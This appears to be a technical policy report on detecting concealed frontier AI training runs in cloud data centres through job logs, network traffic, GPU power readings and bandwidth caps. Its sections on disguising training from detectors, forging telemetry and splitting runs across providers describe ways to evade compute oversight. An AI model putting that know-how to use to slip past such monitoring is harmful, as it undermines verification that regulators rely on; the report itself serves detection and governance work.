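Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer that starts too early is stuck with old methods and chips. For a given release date, a run of T years gets computing time proportional to T, but starts with the technology available T years before release. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power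 a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027.

The same formula implies a limit on how far a developer can reduce the number of chips by training for longer. Spreading a run over a year instead of 90 days cuts the number of chips by three-quarters if the FLOP total stays fixed, but by only about 30% if the model has to be equally good on the same release date. The 30% figure may be too low, because a developer can add new chips during a run. Still, a developer that trains slowly to occupy less of a fleet loses much of the reduction and leaves a longer chain of jobs in the log.

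### Ordinary jobs in the same clusters

Most jobs in AI clusters are tiny, and a few large ones use most of the chip time. The table combines figures from *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* for Acme's two clusters, from Kokolis and colleagues for Meta's, and from *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) for a Japanese cluster that a single project used in early 2025.

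| Cluster | GPUs | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme, Kalos | 2,416 | Evaluation: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of chip time | Pre-training: 3.2% of jobs, 94.0% of chip time |
| Acme, Seren | 2,288 | Not comparable | Pre-training: 0.9% of jobs, 69.5% of chip time |
| Meta, RSC-1 | 16,000 | Within one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of chip time | 256 or more GPUs: 66% of chip time |
| Meta, RSC-2 | 8,000 | Within one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of chip time | 256 or more GPUs: 52% of chip time |
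| SAKURAONE | 800 | One server: 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of chip time | 17 or more servers: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of chip time |

Long jobs are rare too. At Acme, the median job lasted two minutes, and fewer than 5% of jobs ran for more than a day. Alibaba's median was five hours, because its cluster has more long-running services and training. On SAKURAONE, 13.6% of the jobs that used 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week.

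A frontier run would therefore soon top a log sorted by chip-hours. Whether anybody found it suspicious would depend on the cluster. At Acme, an observer would expect a few pre-training jobs to use nearly all the compute. In Alibaba's shared cluster, where training of all kinds makes up about a fifth of the workload, no other job would be as large as one with 37,000 chips.

These logs could mislead an observer in two ways. Jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the chip time on SAKURAONE, mostly because researchers set a generous limit and stopped the training when the model no longer improved, so a cancelled job may have produced a finished model. A job may also hold chips without using them. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that 52.7% of the execution records studied from Alibaba's cluster belonged to work that never became ready to run,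 despite having been given enough GPUs. To learn how much a job computed, an observer has to compare the scheduler's entries with readings from the chips.

### Serving deployments and reinforcement learning

A large service can also hold thousands of chips for months. Online inference makes up more than half of the workload in Alibaba's cluster, and one method of serving language models there went from using an average of 1,041 GPUs a day to 3,841 within the six months. Li and colleagues found that serving tasks ran for about as long as training tasks, and developers' interactive sessions ran longest. A detector that looked only for many chips held for a long time would often mistake a chatbot service for a training run.

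At Alibaba, activity on the chips serving users rose and fell with the time of day, while the training chips stayed busy around the clock. This difference was much clearer in the chip readings than in the scheduler's entries, because departments requested more GPUs during the day for training as well as serving. Midday heat also made Llama 3's training speed vary over the day, but only by 1–2%.

A service also consists of many independent copies of a model, called replicas, and the provider can start or stop each one without affecting the others. Most replicas are probably small. Among the services that ran Alibaba's Qwen models in one month, those using models with under 30 billion parameters (individual weights) took 60.9% of the GPU-hours, and those using models with over 100 billion took 4.1%. The log of a growing service would therefore contain many small allocations with different start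 times, whereas an ordinary training run has one large allocation or a chain of them.

Chips break in both cases, but a broken chip in a service stops one replica while the others keep answering requests. In the K2 training run, one failed GPU forced all 480 to restart. An observer could look for thousands of chips that repeatedly stop and resume together.

Meta has weakened this last sign for reasons unrelated to hiding. By its estimate, restarting a whole job on 100,000 GPUs takes ten minutes, so failures every 18 minutes would leave only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues divide the job into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group restarts. This raises useful time to 80%. In the scheduler's log, such a failure looks more like the loss of a replica in a service. But the groups are far larger than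 most replicas, they exchange updates throughout the training, and the healthy ones pause for about three minutes while the job recovers.

It is not known how often these differences would lead an observer to the right answer. The *TRACE artifact*, the published code of a project on detecting large training runs from data-centre records, includes 20,284 constructed test cases, but it states that these measure how consistent its rules are, not how well they detect training runs. Real records are hard to publish. The project withheld a provider's account data because rare combinations of hardware, time, network position and cost could identify a customer even without a name.

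Reinforcement learning makes the logs harder to interpret because its rollouts run as inference. Separate copies of the model can produce them, and one copy can fail without stopping the rest. The closest category in Alibaba's records is offline inference, which includes evaluating models and generating data. It makes up 21.6% of the workload, and almost all of it runs at low priority, so the scheduler may interrupt it for more important work. Neither Alibaba's categories nor Acme's distinguish rollouts from other inference.

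If rollouts take most of a run's chips, fewer chips have to start and stop together than the run's total computing suggests. The absence of a daily rhythm is also weaker evidence of training, since offline inference does not depend on when users are active either. Offline inference at Alibaba did fall sharply at weekends, perhaps because people submit much of it by hand, and an automated run would have no reason to slow down then. The rollouts are still tied to the training job, which needs their scores and supplies them with new weights. An observer who could link them to that job would see one large project, but each rollout job's entry on its own might look like routine evaluation.

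## What training traffic looks like on the network

A scheduler's log records which machines a job held, but not which machines worked together on one calculation. Network traffic reveals this, because chips that train a model together exchange data throughout the run. How much of this exchange a provider can see depends on which wires carry it.

### Three networks

The fastest links in an AI data centre join chips close together, usually in one server or rack. Nvidia calls its version NVLink. A separate network, the fabric, joins the servers and racks through switches, using fast Ethernet or a specialised technology called InfiniBand. Calabria (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics*, distinguishes this fabric from the front-end network, the ordinary network that connects servers to storage, users and the provider's management systems. Some sites also give storage its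 own switches. On SAKURAONE, the 800-GPU Japanese cluster, each server has eight ports of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for the fabric, two for storage and a slow one for management.

Providers routinely measure the traffic on their networks. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025), a paper on diagnosing slow training jobs at Huawei Cloud, reports that operators of training platforms commonly have their switches copy parts of the passing packets to a separate server. This produces flow records, which list the sender, receiver, start time, size and duration of each transfer. Network cards also count the bytes they send and receive.

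Traffic inside a server never reaches these switches. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, notes that the links inside a server are hard to inspect without special hardware, whereas standard tools can capture Ethernet traffic between servers. The provider can still read the total volume of traffic inside a server from the chips' telemetry.

The front-end network is the cheapest to monitor because everything that enters or leaves a site passes through a few fibres. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that monitoring devices there would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for devices on the optical part of the fabric.

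A growing part of the network is hard for outsiders to monitor, because manufacturers are joining more chips with the fastest links. Those links are often copper, so an inspector can't simply split off a copy of the signal as with optical fibre. Cankaya points out that Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier run could finish without its traffic passing through a monitoring device placed between pods. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip and 35% utilisation, such a pod could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over five months.

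### How chips combine their results

Engineers usually divide a large training job in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer of the model and exchange results many times per step, so teams normally keep those chips in one server. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results to the chips that hold the next layers. In data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different examples.

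Data parallelism produces the network traffic most specific to training. Each copy of the model processes different examples, so each calculates a different gradient in the backward pass. The copies must combine these gradients before they update their weights, or they would become different models. Copies of a finished model that answer requests have no gradients to combine, so they don't produce this traffic.

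The usual method is a ring all-reduce. Suppose that N chips each hold a gradient of S bytes. The software arranges the chips in a ring and cuts each gradient into N equal pieces. In every round, each chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each chip holds the complete sum for one piece. The chips then pass these finished pieces around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them. Each round moves S/N bytes per chip, so the total is:

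bytes sent per chip = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S

Each chip sends S bytes when there are two chips and almost 2S when there are hundreds, after which adding more barely changes the amount. Software can also arrange the chips as a tree, which needs fewer rounds and suits small messages, but Avesani and colleagues show that the average volume per chip is the same.

A model with 400 billion parameters might be trained as multiple copies, each split evenly over 16 chips. Each chip then holds gradients for 25 billion parameters, which take up 50 GB at 2 bytes per value. At each step, it combines these gradients with those on the chips that hold the same part of the other copies, sending about 100 GB if there are many copies. If a step takes 10 seconds, the chip sends an average of 10 GB/s. A chip that serves users and produces 1,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends 4 KB/s, or 2.5 million times less.

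The training figure assumes that the copies synchronise at every step and don't compress their gradients, and it excludes tensor and pipeline traffic. The inference figure counts only bare text. Cankaya estimates that a common format for streaming answers adds enough labels to bring each token to about 250 bytes, which would reduce the difference to a factor of 40,000. The inference figure also excludes traffic among chips that serve one model together, which is a much larger omission.

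Measurements on SAKURAONE support the training estimate of 10 GB/s. In the busiest minute of a 512-GPU job, Konishi and colleagues recorded 22.6 GB/s per fabric port, counting both directions, or about 11 GB/s each way if the traffic was balanced. A 256-GPU job reached 18.9 GB/s. The close match is partly luck, since the project mainly trained models with about 70 billion parameters.

Training alternates between computing and exchanging data, which gives its traffic a distinctive rhythm of bursts that last milliseconds and approach the full speed of the link. The pattern is so repetitive that a simulator can skip the steady stretches. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports simulating the traffic up to 120 times faster this way, with an average error of 1% in the transfer times.

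Counters read once a minute, like those on SAKURAONE, average the bursts into a smooth flow. SAKURAONE's switch counters also combined traffic from all the jobs in their part of the cluster, so Konishi and colleagues could not assign it to any one job. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes software that tracks traffic between servers at microsecond resolution. But a library of this kind is part of the software that runs the job, so a tenant hiding a training run would control it.

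Gradient exchange isn't always the most prominent part of the traffic. When Konishi and colleagues profiled one GPU in a 256-GPU training benchmark, pipeline transfers took 91% of its communication time and all-reduces among copies of the model took 4%. An observer looking only for large all-reduces could misjudge such a job.

### Serving traffic on the same links

The contrast between gigabytes for training and kilobytes for inference holds only if each served model fits within a group of chips whose internal traffic nobody counts. Many models are too large for one server and must be split across several. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists the exchanges this requires, which include the same all-reduces as in training when chips share a layer. Xu (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, found that splitting layers this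 way puts a heavy load on the network, while a pipeline moves much less data but takes longer to answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly expresses doubt that traffic inside a server is a useful way to tell training from inference.

Mixture-of-experts models put an especially heavy load on the network. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different servers, the token's intermediate values have to travel to the chosen experts and back at every layer that contains experts. *Communicate the Change* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, moves 4.76 MiB between servers for each token when it runs on 32 GPUs in four servers. A 131,072-token prompt therefore generates 609 GiB of traffic, which takes at least 0.4 seconds to send even at 400 Gb/s per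 GPU.

At that rate, a chip that read 2,000 prompt tokens a second would send about 10 GB/s, as much as in the training example. That reading speed is realistic. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reported about 73,700 input tokens a second for each eight-GPU server, or 9,200 per chip, although some came from a cache and needed little computation. Lower numerical precision would reduce the traffic, but a provider that only counted bytes on the fabric could easily mistake this kind of service for a training run.

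Moving caches between machines adds more traffic. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which it then uses to write the answer. Operators now often read prompts on one set of machines and write answers on another, so the cache has to cross the network. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast eight Nvidia H200s produce this cache from 32,000-token prompts. The rate was 60 Gb/s for MiniMax-M2.5 and 33 Gb/s for Qwen3-235B, but only 4.7 Gb/s for MiMo-V2-Flash, which keeps a full-length cache for only a minority of its layers. The highest of these rates, divided across the eight chips, is 0.9 GB/s per chip, about a tenth of the rate in the training example.

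The Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers propose sending the smaller caches from one data centre to another over ordinary Ethernet, and estimate that a 10,000-GPU site would send about 1.8 terabits per second. If operators adopt this, a large steady flow between two sites will be weaker evidence of training than it is today.

Training and serving still differ in which chips communicate. In the DeepSeek serving example, each copy of the model has its own group of 32 chips, and expert traffic stays within that group. In training, gradients link all the copies, so a single run connects thousands of chips. The direction of traffic also differs. Serving sends caches from the machines that read prompts to those that write answers, while training copies both send and receive gradients. An observer needs flow records to see these differences.

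### Recognising jobs from flow records

LLMPrism, the Huawei Cloud system, reconstructs training jobs from flow records alone. The provider knows which machines each tenant rents but not what jobs run on them. LLMPrism takes one minute of records and puts any two GPUs that exchanged data in the same group. The switch records omit traffic inside servers, so a single job first appears as several groups. LLMPrism then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

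Next, it classifies the exchange between each pair of GPUs. It finds the boundaries between training steps from sudden changes in the time between flows. Within a step, pipeline neighbours send flows of one size, while copies that exchange gradients send flows of several sizes. To resolve ambiguous pairs, it uses the fact that if one GPU shares gradients with a second, and the second with a third, all three must belong to the same set.

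In a test on 2,880 GPUs, the software found 19 training jobs, which Jiang and colleagues confirmed with the tenants. On five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the software classified 96% of the pairs correctly from one minute of records, and the final correction raised this to 100%. For another job of the same size, the reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's logs by less than 0.3%.

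These results are good evidence that a provider that records flows can see the structure of an ordinary training job. They also suggest a way to link the separate entries a long run leaves in a scheduler's log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that counting chips per job is unlikely to work between states, because one customer could split a large job into harmless-looking parts. But the parts would still have to exchange gradients, so flow records could connect them, unless low-communication training made the exchanges rare.

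However, the tests don't show that the software can tell training from inference. The platform exists for training, so the tests give no false-positive rate, the share of harmless jobs that the method would wrongly flag. The tenants also had no reason to disguise their jobs. The software's grouping rule would also group the chips serving a model, and a service in which any prompt-reading machine can send a cache to any answer-writing machine might appear as one very large group. The regular steps of training would probably help distinguish it from inference, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

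Research on other kinds of data-centre traffic offers only indirect support. For a Cambridge dissertation, *Application identification in data centres*, Popeanga (2025) captured traffic from three standard benchmark programs, none of them AI training, and calculated 203 features of each connection. Classifiers identified all three programs without error, and in one case a neural network recognised their performance level with 95% accuracy. Popeanga notes that companies rarely publish traffic records, which makes it hard to test such methods on real workloads.

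*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining communication patterns with the number of chips and how steadily they run near full speed. This seems more promising than relying on the network alone, given how much traffic an expert model can generate.

### Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

An operator could prevent training at scale instead of trying to recognise its traffic. One proposal is to divide the chips into small groups, often called pods, each large enough to serve a complete model. Chips communicate at full speed within a pod, but a cap limits the traffic that leaves it. Each pod can still serve its own copy of a model normally, while a training run spread over many pods has to wait for gradients to pass between them.

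In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent an average of 1 to 3 GB/s between the servers, compared with about 10 KB/s for text inference. Much of this difference arose because the text model ran on a single server and the test left out traffic such as caches moving between machines. They concluded that a cap of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. A low-communication version of the training sent about a hundredth as much data overall but still exceeded that limit whenever the servers synchronised.

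The harmless workloads stayed below the 1 MB/s limit, but image generation came close, peaking at 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. A busier service would need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips did exceed the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or having the inspector check the weights on a trusted server before they enter the pod.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes capping the network traffic of each pod, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction. The company estimates that a fully loaded rack would receive 5 to 6 MB/s of text, or 30 to 60 MB/s if many requests contained images, so the cap would be at least twice what the rack needs. A router would also send each request to a random pod, making it hard for one pod to pass data to another.

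The cap would slow ordinary training greatly. In the 400-billion-parameter example, each pod could first add up its own gradients but would still have to send about 1.6 TB to other pods at every step. At 125 MB/s that takes 3.6 hours, compared with 10 seconds for the original step. Lucid Computing estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model, which it takes to be ten times the size of the current frontier, would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours, and probably more than 1,000 times. Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis behind these estimates, and nobody has built the system or tested it against an adversary. By the same analysis, the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold if the operator, rather than an auditor, decided which pods sit behind which router.

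A cap can't prevent training inside a single pod. But by Lucid Computing's figures for speed and utilisation, one rack training undisturbed would perform about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9 × 10^24 in a year, just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning is the more serious gap, since it consists mostly of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention methods that train only a small set of added weights and so have less to synchronise. They tested neither these methods nor reinforcement learning.

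The cap would also restrict how companies serve their models. A 72-GPU pod that only read prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 would produce about 540 Gb/s of cache, far above the limit of 1 Gb/s, so each pod would have to both read prompts and write responses. DeepSeek has spread the writing stage alone over 18 servers, or 144 GPUs. Random routing would prevent a pod from reusing its cache in the next turn of a conversation, so the whole conversation would have to be read again. Lucid Computing would also move web searches, code execution and other tools outside the pods, and acknowledges that this would disrupt debugging and research.

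A cap's reliability depends on who controls it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivial to fake when the operator is the suspect, because it is software running on the operator's machines. Enforcing a cap against a dishonest operator would require tamper-resistant network devices, inspections of the servers for undeclared connections, and cameras or sealed enclosures. A cloud provider could cap a tenant's bandwidth on its own switches without these measures, but only if the tenant had agreed to run nothing but inference, because customers who rent machines for training need the bandwidth that the cap removes.

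## What a provider's routine chip readings reveal

Besides scheduling records and network traffic, a provider can collect readings from the chips themselves, which operators use to find machines that are overheating, failing or idle. Every Nvidia GPU design since 2016 offers nine of these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job. Rahman and Tajdari built their detector for hidden training on these nine alone, partly because they contain no part of the model, its training data or its users' prompts. More detailed performance counters would give a provider more information, but one method that uses them increases a job's running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

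### What the nine readings measure

| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the time in which any program is running on the chip |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the time in which the chip is reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | Amount of that memory the job occupies |
| Power draw | Electrical power, in watts |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip |
| Processor clock | Speed of the computing cores |
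| Memory clock | Speed of the memory |
| Data sent | Traffic from the chip to the rest of the server over the PCIe bus |
| Data received | Traffic in the other direction |

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines the first reading as the share of a short period, one second at most, in which at least one program was running. A program that uses only a small part of the chip can therefore produce a reading of 100%. This differs from utilisation in the formula for chips, which is the share of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster with 89 servers, found significant discrepancies between NVIDIA's reading and a finer measure of how much of each chip was active.

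Power draw is more informative because it follows different patterns in training and inference. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded it ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. In fine-tuning, each forward pass produced a short stretch of high power and each backward pass a longer, more variable one. When the software saved a checkpoint, computing largely paused and power fell sharply. In serving, power was high while the model processed a prompt and lower while it generated the answer, without the deep, regular drops seen in fine-tuning.

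However, the two patterns can overlap. A serving chip's power draw also repeats in a regular cycle if a fixed number of requests start and finish together. Wang and colleagues also found that a heavier load raises power only until the chip reaches its limit, after which extra work takes longer. A busy serving chip and a training chip can both run at that limit. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves from memory. Of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Some of the closest matches were language models reading prompts.

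For this reason, their detector depends on how the readings change over time. They expect energy use to become a more important sign as people find ways to disguise the others, because training uses about three times as much energy per example as inference. But a provider can apply that ratio only if it knows how many examples a chip has processed, since a chip running inference on three times as many examples could use the same energy as one that is training.

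*POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of how to fit more servers on the same power supply, compared production clusters used for training with others that answered users' requests. The training clusters peaked at 97% of the power available to them and the inference clusters at 79%. A training cluster's power use could jump by 37.5% of its capacity within two seconds, compared with at most 9% for inference. Single servers reached similar peaks in both cases, but inference servers get busy at different times, so their peaks average out across the cluster, whereas the power use of servers training one model rises and falls together.

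Those measurements may not describe today's clusters well, because providers have started to smooth swings in power draw to protect the electricity supply. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that raises power draw during dips and lowers it at peaks. Even a training job that nobody is trying to hide may now draw steadier power than it would have in 2023.

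### Whether the provider can collect them

The volume of data is manageable. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) collected these and other readings every second from 756 GPUs for 31 days. Their software used less than 0.05% of processor time and produced 20 to 100 MB per server per day. At that rate, a million GPUs in eight-GPU servers would produce 2.5 to 12.5 terabytes a day.

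In practice a provider may keep much coarser records. *TAPAS* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ten-minute averages to study the temperature and power of tens of thousands of Microsoft's GPUs. Such averages could reveal chips that stay busy for weeks, but not the patterns within a 30-second window. Temperature is also a poor guide to what a chip is doing. The same study found differences of more than 20°C between GPUs in one data centre under similarly high load and with similarly warm incoming air, and attributed such differences to server layout and manufacturing variation.

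Readings are harder to collect when customers use virtual machines, because a cloud usually gives the virtual machine direct control of the GPU, including the driver, the software through which the nine readings pass. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, explain that the provider then has to use the server's management hardware instead. On their machines, this gave the power of each GPU every five seconds at best. Newer servers offer more, and NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes collecting both power and performance readings this way.

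This weakens Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that the tenant cannot touch the host machine, from which they conclude that the provider's readings are safe. A tenant that controls the driver may be able to withhold or alter those readings. Their results therefore show what a provider could learn with reliable access to the nine readings, which it does not automatically have for every machine it rents out.

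A provider could make monitoring software a condition of the rental. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service would be suitable, and it became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A small program on each server sends readings to a central service, and GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants can choose to install it for free. Nvidia says the service can also check daily that the chips' firmware and settings are genuine, but only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A genuine configuration makes tampering harder, but it isn't a signed record of what the chip did.

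### How well a detector works

In their June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 trained an AI model, 352 served one, and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised.

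The nine readings were taken once a second and divided into overlapping 30-second windows. Each window was summarized by 166 statistics, including averages, variability and how closely a reading repeated itself some seconds later. In the version intended for use, a random forest (a vote among 400 decision trees) first classifies whether the window shows AI work, then whether that work is training. The second step excludes absolute power and memory levels, so a training job cannot pass as inference merely by matching the power level of a typical serving chip.

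The detector labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). The researchers tested it on runs they hadn't used to build it, though they could have used other runs of the same workload. In a stricter test without disguises, they held back every run of the tested workload, and accuracy averaged 97.6%.

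The detector also worked on GPU models it hadn't been built from. The researchers built it from eight models and tested it on undisguised jobs on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. It made no errors on eight of the models and was at least 99.4% accurate on the other, the B200. Detectors built from a single model did worse. Those built from one data-centre chip were still more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips, but those built from a consumer chip often fell below 50% on data-centre hardware. All nine models were Nvidia designs released since 2020, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs or chips from Amazon or Huawei.

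Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training as other work and then improved the detector. The 20 families of disguise all changed how the training program ran, and none tampered with the readings themselves. Some disguises always evaded a detector built only from ordinary jobs. After the researchers added disguised examples, the detector caught every family it had examples of. Its performance on new disguises matters more, since a real evader would not supply examples. When the researchers held back one family at a time, the detector caught 92.2% of the disguised training on average.

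The disguises hardest to detect were designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector. When the improved detector had no examples of a particular family of these disguises, it caught between 43% and 87% of them. The 43% came from fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, which is useful for modifying a finished model but poorly suited to creating a frontier model from scratch. The detector caught at least 99.6% of jobs spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging for finding frontier runs because they always use many chips.

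Some disguises also increased the power drawn by the rest of the machine. On a desktop computer, the researchers measured power at the wall socket and subtracted the GPU's reading. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts for several disguises because they kept the main processor busy. A provider might notice a similar increase by comparing each server's power with that of its GPUs.

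These experiments were much smaller than a frontier run. No job used more than eight GPUs or more than one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The runs took about 65 hours in total, averaging less than three minutes each. The researchers also did not test reinforcement learning or a service that answers many users at once. Such services are among the most common jobs in a real cloud, and they are the jobs a detector most needs to recognise as harmless. Reinforcement learning matters because if most of a run's chips are producing rollouts, a detector that labels those chips as inference is technically right but misses most of the run.

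Every result also assumes that the readings are genuine, and a better classifier can't compensate for forged ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that whoever controls the software can invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, which is why they prefer a sensor outside the operator's control. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where an inspector can trust neither the chip nor its host machine, by looking for signs of use in the timing and memory behaviour of computations.

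### Applying the test results to a million chips

An error rate of 3% is low in a laboratory, where most of the jobs were training. In a large fleet a hidden run may occupy a small share of the chips, and then false flags become a serious problem. The numbers follow from two products:

true flags = recall × chips that are training

false flags = false-positive rate × chips that are not

Suppose a provider has a million chips, 37,000 of them are secretly training a model with 10^26 FLOP, and none of the others are training anything. In a given 30-second window, the detector flags about 36,600 of the training chips (0.989 × 37,000) and about 29,500 of the others (0.0306 × 963,000). Only 55% of the flags are correct, compared with 97% in the researchers' tests.

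| Hidden run | Recall | True flags | False flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, 37,000 chips | 98.9% | 36,600 | 29,500 | 55% |
| 10^26 FLOP, hardest disguise | 42.6% | 15,800 | 29,500 | 35% |
| 10^25 FLOP, 3,700 chips | 98.9% | 3,700 | 30,500 | 11% |

The detector has 2,880 windows to check per chip each day. At the measured rate, it would flag an average harmless chip 88 times a day, so the provider could not investigate every flag. Requiring the detector to be more certain would reduce the false flags, but it would then miss more training.

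The provider can, however, judge all the chips in a job together, because its scheduling and network records show which chips belong to the same job. If the errors were random, a harmless job on 1,000 chips would produce about 31 flags in any window, and rarely more than 45, while a training job of the same size would produce about 989. One window would almost certainly be enough to tell them apart, and a frontier run would keep producing flags at the higher rate on tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks.

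This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Chips working on the same job run the same software, so if a popular chatbot's readings resemble those of training, the detector may flag every chip that serves it. In the worst case, all 29,500 false flags come from one large service, which would look almost as big as the hidden run. Observing the service for longer or on more chips would only repeat the error.

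Rahman and Tajdari's results give some reason to think that most of the detector's errors come from certain kinds of work that consistently resemble training, rather than from random noise. When they lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0%. If most errors were random, eight times as much data should have removed more of them. Their comparison of arithmetic with memory traffic also supports this explanation, since a third of the non-training set-ups overlapped with training. The detector uses more information than that comparison, but the overlap identifies some of the jobs it is most likely to mistake for training.

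Batch (offline) inference may be especially difficult to distinguish from training, since it lacks the daily rhythm of a user-facing service. Lei and colleagues found that chips running batch inference spent 12% of their time loaded but inactive, nearly the same as the 13% for training. Synchronised power changes within a single server are also weak evidence of training, since Wang and colleagues observed them in GPUs that jointly serve one model.

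Several flags on the same job are therefore strong evidence that it resembles training, but weaker evidence that it is training. To tell the difference, a provider needs evidence with different sources of error, such as its network and failure records. If tens of thousands of flagged chips also exchange data throughout the job and stop and restart together, innocent explanations become unlikely, because separate copies of a served model would not do this. Nobody has measured how often this combination of evidence would mislead a provider in a real fleet.

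### Where training is allowed

A reliable "training" label is most useful where nobody should be training, such as on chips rented only for inference or during an agreed pause. It is less useful at most large providers, because they or their tenants train models openly.

If 200,000 of the million chips were openly training models, roughly the share in Alibaba's shared cluster, a perfect detector would flag them along with the 37,000 hidden ones, so only 16% of the flagged chips would belong to the hidden run. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, that figure would be 14%. The better detector hardly helps, because it still flags the open training that the provider already knows about. To find the hidden run, the provider would have to compare the flagged jobs with a list of those that tenants or internal teams had declared.

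Even then, a developer could declare a job but understate its size, and the nine readings offer only a rough check on that. Legal thresholds are set in FLOP, but Nvidia's utilisation reading measures the share of time in which any program was running. A chip could show 100% for 90 days whether it ran at 15% or 35% of its rated speed. On 37,000 H100s, that difference in speed separates a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold, from one of 10^26.

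## Splitting a run across accounts, sites or providers

The job logs, network traffic and chip readings described so far expose a frontier run mainly through its size. A developer could therefore split the run so that no observer sees all of it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this tactic, called compute structuring, to money launderers breaking a large payment into smaller ones to stay below the amount that banks must report. The legal thresholds apply to a model's total compute, so splitting a run doesn't free its developer from any duty and only helps against observers who judge each account, site or provider separately.

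### Adding the parts together

Seferis and Fist consider three ways to structure a run. A developer could divide the run in time, with each job continuing from the partly trained weights of the last. The developer could also divide it in parallel, with several accounts or providers training copies of the model and periodically exchanging updates, or disguise it as other work, such as serving a model or forecasting the weather. They think dividing a run in time is the simplest and most affordable option because the technical work barely changes.

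Running the parts of a training run one after another on different hosts shortens each job but doesn't reduce the number of chips it uses, so each host still sees a very large synchronised job, for weeks instead of months. Running the parts at the same time makes each job smaller, but they have to keep exchanging data until the run ends.

In their method for detecting structuring, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run. They also assume that each provider knows who its customers are and records every job's chips, duration, internal bandwidth and outside traffic. Providers would also have to tell one another, or a central body, about large jobs. Seferis and Fist further assume that the developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that took much longer would be out of date.

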